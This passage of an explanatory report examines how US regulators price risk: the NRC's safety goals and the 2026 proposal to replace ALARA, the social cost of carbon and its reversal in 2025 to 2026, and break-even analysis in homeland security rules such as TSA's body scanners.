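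The staff made its recommendation despite the calculations. They seem to have mattered more in 2015, when comparison with the safety goal gave the Commission a clear reason to stop. Sweden had reached the opposite result in the 1980s by starting from a different limit. Its government wanted to prevent long-term contamination of large areas, so it required reactor owners to keep nearly all the radioactive cesium inside the plant even after a meltdown. Utilities installed filters to comply.

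### Harms that the goals leave out

The 1986 objectives count only deaths from radiation, so they leave out deaths caused by evacuation. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident, and Japanese authorities have attributed over 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardship of evacuation and displacement. The accident was still minor by the objectives' measure, because it caused no early radiation deaths among the public. A successful evacuation makes a plant look safer under the objectives because it reduces the dose, even if the evacuation itself kills people.

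The NRC has considered filling this gap several times. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers but could not find a sound basis for a limit. In 2000 the staff acknowledged that a goal for land contamination would send a clear message, but recommended against one because their models were poor at predicting contamination far from a plant. They suggested instead a general statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. According to an NRC meeting transcript, the Commission rejected that wording and would allow only a phrase about considering the need to minimize such impacts. It then decided not to issue a revised policy.

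After Fukushima, the NRC again considered how its regulation should account for economic damage. Most of the advisory committee wanted it to explore a rule change, but three members preferred to update the guidance for cost-benefit analysis. In March 2013, a day after its first decision on vents, the Commission chose to update the guidance. It added that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety.

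This position is defensible because limits on core damage and large releases reduce every kind of harm from an accident, and the cost-benefit analysis counts property damage. But a proposal that fails the safety-goal screening may never reach that analysis. Screening first can therefore determine the result for an accident like Fukushima, in which most of the loss is economic and social.

The goals also leave out sabotage. The Commission wrote in 1983 that it had no basis for measuring that risk.

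### Changes in 2026

The NRC finalized Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, in March 2026. That was more than a year ahead of its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). NRC staff had wanted to make the two health objectives binding requirements, but in 2024 the Commission told them to remove the objectives from the text. The draft it published for comment that October let applicants propose their own measure of a plant's overall risk, which could still be the objectives. Designers who use an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 already check new designs against the figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million.

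A second change concerns ALARA, the principle for which regulators first needed a price per person-rem. It currently requires licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable," even when everyone is already within the legal limits. If a $1,000 shield would spare a plant's workers one person-rem, ALARA favors installing it. The principle is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, so no dose is completely safe.

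An executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and the principle. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed to replace ALARA in its regulations with a "graded approach," in which licensees take specified measures that become stricter as doses approach the limit. The draft rule calls the current system too subjective and too conservative at very low doses. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that it was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

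The dose limits would stay the same, but with more exceptions. Workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits, and the NRC could allow higher public doses case by case. The changes also include higher thresholds for public dose and routine releases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*).

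Under the proposal, the NRC would continue to use the linear no-threshold model, according to the American Institute of Physics, which also reports that the draft gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a threshold for reasonable cost. This combination is awkward because, if harm is proportional to dose, cheap reductions below the limit are still worth making, which is the argument for ALARA. The legal limit for a member of the public is a tenth of a rem a year. By the EPA's estimate, someone who received that dose would have about a 6 in 100,000 yearly risk of fatal cancer, roughly 30 times the 1986 objective. People near reactors receive far less, and the draft keeps a separate constraint on routine releases. But the comparison shows how much of the protection has come from keeping doses well below the limit.

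The NRC estimates that the change would save about $10.5 million a year, of which $9.5 million would go to industry. At the agency's price of $5,200 per person-rem, the savings would be cancelled out if the total dose to workers and the public rose by about 2,000 person-rem a year, enough to cause a little more than one expected cancer death. The agency expects its remaining standards and industry practice to prevent large increases in dose.

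The proposal does not appear to be final yet. The comment period closed on August 31, 2026, and ASNT, a professional society for industrial testing, says the rule could take effect in early 2027. On October 22 the NRC announced a different rule, on the use of government test data, which it described as the first major change to its reactor regulations finalized under the executive order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). A companion proposal from July covers reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, and the agency calls its changes the most significant in years, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

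## The social cost of carbon from simulation models

The NRC can price a person-rem with two inputs, a cancer risk and a value of a statistical life. Carbon dioxide is much harder to price because each ton warms the planet very slightly for centuries, and the damage depends on how much other carbon dioxide is in the air, how rich people are by then, and whether the climate changes abruptly. Nobody has records of a world 4 degrees warmer, so economists use simulations to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of all future damage from emitting one more ton.

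US agencies used values from $1 to $190 a ton before 2025, when the White House told them to stop pricing emissions.

### From one more ton to a price

The method in the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) has four parts: projections of population, income and emissions; a climate model; estimates of the damage from warming; and discounting. Analysts run the calculation once, then again with a small pulse of emissions added in one year and everything else unchanged. They divide the extra damage in each later year by the number of tons in the pulse, then discount the results and add them up.

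A simple version fits on paper. Suppose that world income is $100 trillion a year and grows by 1.5 percent annually, that warming stays at 2 degrees Celsius, and that damage as a percentage of income is 0.25 times the square of the warming. (An influential early model used a similar formula.) Two degrees then cost 1 percent of income, or $1 trillion a year. An extra billion tons of carbon dioxide raises the temperature by about 0.00045 degrees, which adds $450 million to the yearly damage, or 45 cents per ton. The warming lasts for centuries, so the damage recurs every year and grows with the economy. Over 300 years it adds up as follows:

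| Discount rate | Price per ton | Share of the price from damage more than a century away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $135 | 67% |
| 2% | $70 | 50% |
| 3% | $30 | 22% |
| 5% | $13 | 3% |
| 7% | $8 | 0.5% |

The physical damage is the same in every row. At 1.5 percent, the discount rate equals the growth rate, so each year's damage counts equally. Without the 300-year cutoff, the price would be infinite.

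### Discounting over generations

When one person gives up money now to have more later, market interest rates are a reasonable guide to the trade-off. Over centuries, one set of people pays and another benefits. Economists often derive a rate for this case from a formula published by Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of income per person. The term ρ measures how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. The term η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

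Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, saw no ethical reason to give less weight to people born later. He set ρ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity would die out before the damage occurred. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, this gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. The Yale economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for ρ and 2 for η, which gives 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. He objected that Stern's rate did not match how people save and invest. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's. Much of this disagreement is about ethics, so better climate data would not resolve it.

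Uncertainty about future interest rates is a reason to discount distant harms at a low rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A $1,000 loss in 200 years is worth $137 today at 1 percent and 6 cents at 5 percent, an average of about $68. Discounting at the average rate of 3 percent would give less than $3. The EPA's 2023 method allows for this uncertainty with rates that start at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent and decline over time.

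### How the federal value changed

The US government began to price emissions regularly after it lost a lawsuit. When the Transportation Department set fuel economy standards for light trucks, it counted the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero because estimates varied so widely. In November 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that this was arbitrary. The judges accepted that there was a range of values but wrote that the right one was "certainly not zero." The EPA dates the ruling to 2008, when the court reissued its opinion.

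Agencies at first took their own figures from the academic literature. In 2009 the White House set up an interagency working group, which published common values the next year. The main changes since then look like this for a ton emitted in 2020:

| Year | Price per ton | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | First common method: average of three models, worldwide damage, 3 percent discount rate |
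| 2013 | $43 | Newer versions of the same models |
| 2017 | $1 to $7 | Damage inside the United States only, at 7 and 3 percent |
| 2021 | $51 | Return to the earlier method, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | New climate and damage models, 2 percent discount rate |

The first two values are in 2007 dollars. The difference between the 2013 value of $43 and the 2021 value of $51 is due to inflation, apart from a small technical correction.

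The 2017 figures, reported in Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024), came from the same models as before. At a 3 percent discount rate, leaving out damage abroad cut the price from about $50 to $7. Raising the rate to 7 percent cut it further, to $1. The asteroid estimates raised the same question of whose losses to count. Carbon dioxide adds a reason to count everyone's, because a country that ignores damage abroad can hardly expect others to cut emissions on its behalf. The EPA later added that the models behind the domestic figures missed many of the ways damage abroad affects Americans.

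The jump to $190 is harder to break down. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) argues that the EPA never showed how much each change contributed. It adds that the agency assumed future emissions would be less than a third of those in the earlier estimates. That should have lowered the price, because an extra ton does less harm in a cooler world.

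Kevin Rennert and colleagues published one of the EPA's three damage models in *Nature* in 2022. It gives $185 a ton at a 2 percent discount rate and $80 at 3 percent. By that model's estimates, newer science alone would have raised the price from $51 to roughly $80 at the old 3 percent rate, and lowering the rate to 2 percent would have more than doubled it. The EPA justified the lower rate with evidence on market interest rates.

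### Catastrophe in the early models

The working group's three models treated catastrophe in different ways. In 2000, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer used a 1990s survey of experts to estimate catastrophic losses for DICE, Nordhaus's model. They assumed a 1.2 percent chance of permanently losing 30 percent of world income at 2.5 degrees of warming, and a 6.8 percent chance at 6 degrees. The expected losses are 0.36 and 2 percent of income, which they raised to about 1 and 7 percent, largely because people dislike risk. They added these amounts to the ordinary damage, so each run of DICE includes a modest, certain loss instead of a chance of catastrophe.

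Chris Hope of Cambridge University included catastrophes in the 2009 version of his model, PAGE. A sudden "discontinuity" becomes possible at a threshold between 2 and 4 degrees of warming. Each further degree adds 10 to 30 percentage points to its probability, and if it happens, Europe loses another 5 to 25 percent of its income. Earlier versions had a higher threshold and smaller losses, so this change was one reason for the increase in 2013. The third model, Richard Tol's FUND, had no separate catastrophe.

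A term like Hope's can add as much to the price as all the ordinary damage. In the example above, suppose each degree of warming adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the world has permanently lost a tenth of its income. The extra billion tons then raises that chance by 0.0045 percentage points. A tenth of world income is $10 trillion a year, so the expected loss is another $450 million a year, which doubles every price in the table.

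The working group knew that an average might understate the danger, so in addition to the averages at three discount rates, it published the 95th percentile of the results at 3 percent. In 2010, this fourth value was $81 for a ton emitted in 2020. The EPA describes it as a way to acknowledge that society prefers to avoid risk. But the percentile comes from the models' results, so it can't include harms that the models leave out. The group had also cut off the distribution of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) at 10 degrees.

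### What tipping points add

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, as when an ice sheet begins an unstoppable collapse. The EPA left most tipping points out of its 2023 estimates, along with most damage from extreme weather, and said the true cost was therefore probably higher. In Rennert and colleagues' model, almost all of the $185 comes from gradual harms: $90 from heat-related deaths, $84 from crop losses, and $11 from energy use and sea-level rise.

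In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Simon Dietz and colleagues combined published models of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, the release of methane from the seabed, the melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and the death of the Amazon rainforest. Together, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent in the main estimate, with a 10 percent chance of more than doubling it. A weaker Atlantic current slightly lowered the cost, because it would cool some countries that are otherwise getting hotter.

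In 2016, Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek found a far larger effect. In their model, tipping points raised the price from $15 to $116. They assumed that passing one tipping point could make others more likely, and that people would pay extra to avoid a risk they couldn't predict. They took the probabilities from a survey of experts and assumed how much income each event would cost.

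Lenton and several others, led by the economist Steve Keen, later argued that the 25 percent figure was irreconcilable with the scientific literature. They may be right that it is too low, because Dietz and colleagues could include only effects that someone had already modeled. But the higher estimate depends on losses that its authors had to assume. Economists know much less about what an ice sheet collapse would cost than climate scientists know about what would cause one.

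### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected damage from climate change may have no finite value, a result he called the dismal theorem.

He started from the fact that scientists have only limited data on climate sensitivity. From the published studies, he judged the chance that it exceeds 10 degrees to be about 1 percent. When people estimate both the average and the spread of a quantity from a few observations, they have to allow for the spread being much larger than it looks. That gives the distribution a fat tail, in which the probability shrinks slowly as the warming gets more extreme.

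The other ingredient is that money matters more to poor people. Suppose an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved. If warming can halve incomes again and again, the value of a dollar multiplies by four each time. To find out what a guaranteed future dollar is worth today, an economist multiplies its value in each possible future by the probability of that future, and adds up the results:

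| Income left | Value of a dollar | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: contribution | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 in 10 | 0.40 | 1 in 10 | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 1 in 80 | 0.20 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 1 in 270 | 0.24 |
| 1/64 | 4,096 | 1 in 1 million | 0.004 | 1 in 2,160 | 1.9 |
| 1/1,024 | About 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 105 |

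With the thin tail, the contributions shrink, and their total is about 0.67 including the rows not shown. With the fat tail, they eventually grow without limit, so the total is infinite. An infinite total, taken literally, means that people today should give up almost everything they have to make that future slightly less poor.

Weitzman did not recommend this. He thought analysts should limit the loss, for instance by putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, but that the price would then depend heavily on the limit they chose. The pandemic estimates had a similar problem, but there the world's population provided a natural limit, and no comparable fact establishes how much the survival of civilization is worth.

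Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible, because it implies that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of losing everything. By that reasoning, the United States should have spent most of its federal budget on asteroid searches, but NASA spent $4 million a year. Nordhaus also ran DICE with very high climate sensitivity and found that a catastrophe also required steep damage and a failure to cut emissions, and governments could still cut emissions if they saw extreme warming coming.

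Nordhaus seems right that nobody behaves as if the expected loss were infinite. His argument that governments can act in time is weaker, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and they may learn the true climate sensitivity too late. Weitzman's warning also applies when the expected loss is finite. If most of that loss comes from outcomes nobody has observed, the price mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions about them.

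### Pindyck's objection to the damage functions

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the problem went beyond the tail. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he concluded that we can learn very little about climate policy from the models. He argued that the modelers had no theory or data to support their damage functions, the formulas that convert warming into lost income, and had essentially made them up.

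Weitzman's alternative to the DICE formula shows how much freedom modelers had in estimating losses from warming. At 2.5 degrees of warming, one version of the DICE formula implies a loss of 1.5 percent of income, and Weitzman's implies 1.7 percent. No available data could show which was more accurate. At 6 degrees, the DICE formula implies a loss of 8 percent, and Weitzman's implies 50 percent. At 12 degrees, which would make much of the planet too hot for people to survive outdoors, the DICE formula implies that the world would still have three-quarters of its income.

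This objection applies only partly to the EPA's 2023 models, which base their estimates of heat deaths and crop losses on real observations. But those observations come from the present climate, and the models extrapolate from them to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced.

Pindyck still wanted a price on carbon. He proposed asking experts how likely climate change was to cause a very large loss of income, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. Dividing the value of the avoided loss by the tons of avoided emissions gives an average price per ton. He surveyed several hundred experts, and their answers implied a price of more than $200 a ton. Including only the experts who were most confident in their answers, and removing outliers, lowered it to $80 to $100. The method relies on as much guesswork as before, but makes it easier to see.

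### The reversal in 2025

In an executive order on January 20, 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency working group, withdrew its estimates and told the EPA to consider eliminating the calculation. The Transportation Department barred the use of the estimates nine days later, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*.

The White House went further in May. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly required it. He said that even an agency that had to estimate the tons emitted should not put a dollar value on them. Jeffrey Clark, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. The uncertainties he listed included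 future population, economic growth, technology and discount rates, all of which economists also regard as serious difficulties. He also listed whether human emissions were changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled.

Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped develop the first federal values, told Lisa Friedman of *The New York Times* that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. He said a policy could assume that climate change had no effects, but that would not make it true.

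The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, by an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates, is more sympathetic to the decision. It argues that the models can produce virtually any number depending on which reasonable assumptions they use, so politicians and judges can use them to justify almost any decision. But it rejects the conclusion behind the decision, arguing that a harm can be large even if nobody can measure it. Governments, for example, try to prevent nuclear war without calculating what it would cost.

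That distinction seems right. Clark's list is a good argument for using wide ranges, or for basing decisions on something other than a price, but not for leaving the harm out of a calculation that still includes the cost of preventing it. The first Trump administration had at least used a value of $1 to $7. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants without putting a value on the added emissions (Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*).

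### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for many of the rules that had used the price. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In the finding, the EPA concluded that these gases threaten public health and welfare, and the Act then required it to regulate emissions from new vehicles.

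The EPA gave mainly legal reasons for the repeal. It now reads the act as covering only pollutants with direct local or regional effects. It also argues that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. In its 2025 proposal, it had also argued that the science was too uncertain, relying partly on a report by five scientists chosen by the Energy Department. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the law on open meetings and balanced membership when it set up that group, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

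The EPA estimated that repealing the vehicle standards would benefit Americans by as much as $1 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the EPA's own analysis projected higher emissions. But the agency assigned no cost to them because it thought uncertainty in the estimates would swamp any change in temperature. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* argues that small changes from many policies add up. The research group included climate damage and replaced the EPA's assumption that buyers benefit from only 2.5 years of fuel savings. It found that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost society at least $700 billion through 2050.

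The EPA's argument from small temperature changes would rule out almost any estimate of the social cost of carbon. In the earlier example, a billion tons warms the planet by less than a thousandth of a degree, which no thermometer could detect, but causes $70 billion in damage at a 2 percent discount rate. Analysts compare two runs of the same model, and most of the uncertainty affects both, so they don't need to know the future temperature to within a thousandth of a degree.

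In September the EPA finished repealing most of the power plant limits and proposed to give up its authority over greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the repeal, estimates that it could add 7.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide through 2047 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Without further discounting, those emissions would cost $1.4 trillion at $190 a ton, about $380 billion at $51, and $7.5 billion at $1. In late October the administration also decided to rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher, 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA had published its $190 estimate in the analysis for those methane limits.

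### The lawsuits

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the endangerment repeal on February 18, 2026, and a coalition of 24 states and some cities and counties followed in March, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Several challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider. By mid-August the federal appeals court in Washington had not scheduled the main arguments, and Jones reported that the litigation was still pending on November 19. Environmental groups and states have separately challenged the power plant repeal in the same court.

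The 2007 ruling against a value of zero may not help the challengers much. It came from a different appeals court, whose decisions do not bind the one in Washington. Also, under Clark's memo, if a court decides that a statute requires a money value, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence," the practice of declining to follow a court's decision in other cases.

The administration has a more immediate problem in the Supreme Court, which heard a case in October about whether Boulder, Colorado, can sue oil companies for climate damage under state law. The Justice Department argues that state courts would displace the EPA as the main regulator of greenhouse gases, but the EPA says it has no power to regulate them from vehicles. Michael Gerrard, director of Columbia University's Sabin Center, thinks the repeal weakened the department's case, according to *A Supreme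 Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026). The department can still argue that the Constitution reserves the subject to the federal government.

### A number that changes with the president

Each new president since 2017 has changed the federal price of carbon within about ten weeks of taking office. The $190 value lasted about 14 months. By contrast, the NRC's interim price for radiation dose lasted 20 years, and the 140-meter target for asteroids has been law since 2005.

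The evidence for the NRC's $1,000 was also weak, so weak evidence can't be the whole explanation. Few people outside the nuclear industry had a reason to fight over the NRC's figure. But the social cost of carbon could decide whether rules affecting cars, power plants and oil wells passed a cost-benefit test, and agencies had used it in more than 150 regulatory actions, according to Global ELR. The working group's estimates also had no basis in legislation, which the 2025 order gave as one of its reasons. Presidents had created the group by executive action, so another president could abolish it the same way, without waiting for Congress or taking public comments.

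A future president could restore the price just as quickly, but the repeal of the endangerment finding may last longer. If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, a later administration could not regulate them under that act, whatever price it put on a ton of emissions.

In 2009 Britain stopped basing its carbon price on estimates of damage, partly because they were so uncertain, and instead based it on the cost of meeting its climate targets, which Parliament had made legally binding the year before. The price now depends on the cost of clean technology, so officials can calculate it without estimating the damage from a catastrophe. The Center on Global Energy Policy article suggests that a future US administration might also do without a damage estimate, but that Congress is unlikely to set binding targets soon.

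## Break-even analysis when no probability is available

Economists who price carbon have models that produce a figure, however much they disagree about it. Officials trying to prevent a terrorist attack often have no model they trust, and decline to state a probability at all. They can still use break-even analysis, which works backward from the cost of a measure to the reduction in risk that would justify it:

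required reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from one event

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard breaks even if it cuts the disaster's yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The agency then asks whether a cut that large is plausible.

The second step is the hard one, because a safeguard can't remove more risk than there is:

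| Yearly probability without the safeguard | Share of the risk it must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | It cannot break even |

Break-even analysis works best when officials know how many events to expect and lack only a money value. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes a Justice Department rule on wheelchair access to public toilets. For one type of room, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by $32.6 million a year. The department expected people with disabilities to use these rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were worth just under 5 cents a use. Most people can judge whether that value is reasonable, but few can judge whether a scanner prevents one bombing every ten years.

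### The federal guidance

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommended break-even analysis in Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, for cases where an agency cannot put an important benefit into dollars. The agency calculates how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. Homeland security officials have relied on this passage when the missing number was a probability. For rules with annual economic effects above $1 billion, the circular also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, so a break-even calculation alone would not be enough.

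OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version in November 2023 and lasted about 14 months. A White House executive order (2025) then required OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which is now in force. The change may matter less than it appears to. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a journal article on the revision, argues that most commenters focused on the wording and paid little attention to the work needed to put either version into practice.

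### Body scanners at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, began installing body scanners in 2008. Unlike metal detectors, they can find plastic explosives under clothing. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered TSA to take public comments on the policy, and in 2013 TSA published a proposed rule. In it, TSA argued for the scanners' cost-effectiveness in one sentence, stating that the chance of a successful attack "generally decreases" as it installs them. The supporting risk analysis was classified.

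After complaints about this, TSA added a break-even analysis to the final rule. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts the cost at $204.57 million a year. For the loss, the agency imagined a passenger blowing up an airliner and killing everyone on board. It valued each death at $9.1 million and added the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response:

| Aircraft | Assumed loss | Scanners break even if they prevent one such attack every |
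|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | 5.25 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1.3 billion | 6.4 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | 13.6 years |
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | 23.5 years |

TSA published no estimate of how often such attacks would happen without scanners. It listed four plots since 2001 that involved non-metallic explosives, but they are weak evidence for scanners at American checkpoints. Richard Reid, who hid a bomb in his shoe, boarded in Paris. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who hid one in his underwear, boarded in Amsterdam. In the third plot the bombs traveled as cargo, and in the fourth, intelligence agencies obtained the bomb before anyone took it to an airport. TSA also argued that scanners deter attackers, which is reasonable, but the size of that effect can't be measured by counting intercepted bombs.

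The analysis also came too late to affect the main decision. TSA had spent most of $1.4 billion on the program by the end of 2014, and was already using nearly 800 scanners when it published the final rule.

### Documents at the border

RAND, a policy research institute, applied a different version of the method to a 2007 proposal by the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. The proposed rule would require passports or similar documents from people entering the United States by land from elsewhere in the Americas. RAND considered the available data inadequate for a full cost-benefit analysis, so it took an estimate of expected terrorism losses from a commercial model built for insurers and calculated what share of those losses the rule would have to prevent to break even.

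The model estimated expected terrorism losses in the country at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how the researchers valued deaths and injuries. The rule would cost roughly $350 million a year, so it would have to prevent 7 to 13 percent of those losses to break even. If the true risk was half the model's estimate, the required share would double to between 14 and 26 percent.

That is a demanding threshold for a document check at land crossings, since all 19 of the September 11 hijackers had entered the country by air. But RAND's break-even analysis is easier to challenge than TSA's, because it includes an estimate of the total risk, and readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

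TSA had also used break-even analysis, with four attack scenarios, for a proposed security program for large private aircraft. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that is often critical of regulation, gave the analysis 4 out of 5 for its treatment of uncertainty but 0 out of 5 for evidence that the program would work.

*Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis* (Belcore and Ellig, 2008) examined the 13 major rules that the Department of Homeland Security issued in its first five years and found most of the analyses "seriously incomplete." Together, the rules cost at least $4 billion a year. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test*, OMB's annual reports to Congress on the costs and benefits of regulation left out nearly all of the department's rules.

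### Sunstein's defense

From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations, so he saw many of these calculations. He argues that officials will spend a definite sum to reduce a risk whether or not they analyze it, and that they should at least say what they would have to believe for the money to be well spent.

Sunstein thinks the method is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefit. The agency can go ahead without a precise estimate if the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, and should drop the measure if the highest plausible benefit falls short. An agency without bounds can look for comparisons, such as the value of a statistical life, which sets a rough ceiling on what it should pay to prevent an injury. If it finds none, it can offer what he calls a conditional justification, stating the assumptions under which the rule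 would be worth its cost.

One of his examples is a financial regulation that costs $5 billion and might prevent a $1 trillion crisis. If the cost is annual, the regulation has to cut the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points to break even. The United States has had two crises at least that severe in the past century, or about a 2 percent chance a year, so the regulation would have to prevent about one in four. That requirement is demanding but not absurd, and economists could look for evidence on it more easily than on a vague claim about safety.

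The scanner rule supports part of his case. In 2013 the public had only TSA's assurance that scanners reduced risk. By 2016 anyone could check the assumed losses and see that the agency had cut its cost estimate by almost a third, mainly by recalculating staff time.

Sunstein concedes that without bounds, critics could call break-even analysis little more than a hunch. In such cases he expects it mainly to show what information is missing.

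### What the critics dispute

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Berkeley law professor Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can supply reliable upper and lower bounds for break-even analysis. Agencies turn to the method because they don't know enough to make an estimate, and the same ignorance makes their bounds unreliable. Officials also tend to round small risks down to zero, as they do with pandemics. Farber's examples of disasters that agencies did not take seriously enough include hijackers using airliners as weapons and a tsunami causing reactor meltdowns.

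He also warns against asking only whether a measure will probably pass. Suppose the $1 billion safeguard has a 90 percent chance of cutting the yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points and a 10 percent chance of cutting it by 2 points. The most likely reduction is far below the required 0.1 points, but the average reduction is about 0.21 points, so the safeguard is worth about twice its cost. An official who asks whether it will "plausibly" break even could answer either way. Calculating the average gives a clear answer, but it requires the probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid.

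The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart make nearly the opposite complaint, that officials exaggerate catastrophes. They argue in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) that the department analyzed the consequences of attacks at length and largely ignored their likelihood. In one scoring system, it gave potential targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for likelihood, then added the two. A target that nobody would attack could therefore outrank one that terrorists were certain to attack. Multiplying likelihood by consequences, as in any calculation of expected loss, would have given the first target zero.

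They applied break-even analysis to all of the extra money the United States was spending on domestic security, which they put at $75 billion a year in 2009. They assumed that the new spending prevented 45 percent of the losses that would occur with no security measures at all, a figure they considered generous. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the attack:

| Loss per attack | Successful attacks without any security measures needed to justify the spending |
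|---|---|
| $100 million (a high estimate for a typical small attack) | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion (the September 11 attacks) | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion (a nuclear explosion at a port) | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear explosion in central New York) | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart object that officials cite the bottom rows of this table to justify spending that goes mostly toward preventing attacks like those in the top row. Their 45 percent is an assumption, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen every ten years, the new spending would prevent only $9 billion of expected losses a year.

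However, their criticism of inflated losses doesn't fit the scanner rule, because TSA counted only direct losses and left out the effect of public fear on air travel and the wider economy. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart, 2013), a comment on the 2013 proposal written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assumed an average loss of $25 billion, at least five times TSA's later figures. It also assumed a much higher cost, $1.2 billion a year, because Harper and his coauthors expected TSA to install 1,800 scanners. With these figures, scanners break even if they prevent one successful bombing about every 21 years. That is within TSA's range, yet Harper and his coauthors concluded that scanners were clearly not worth the money.

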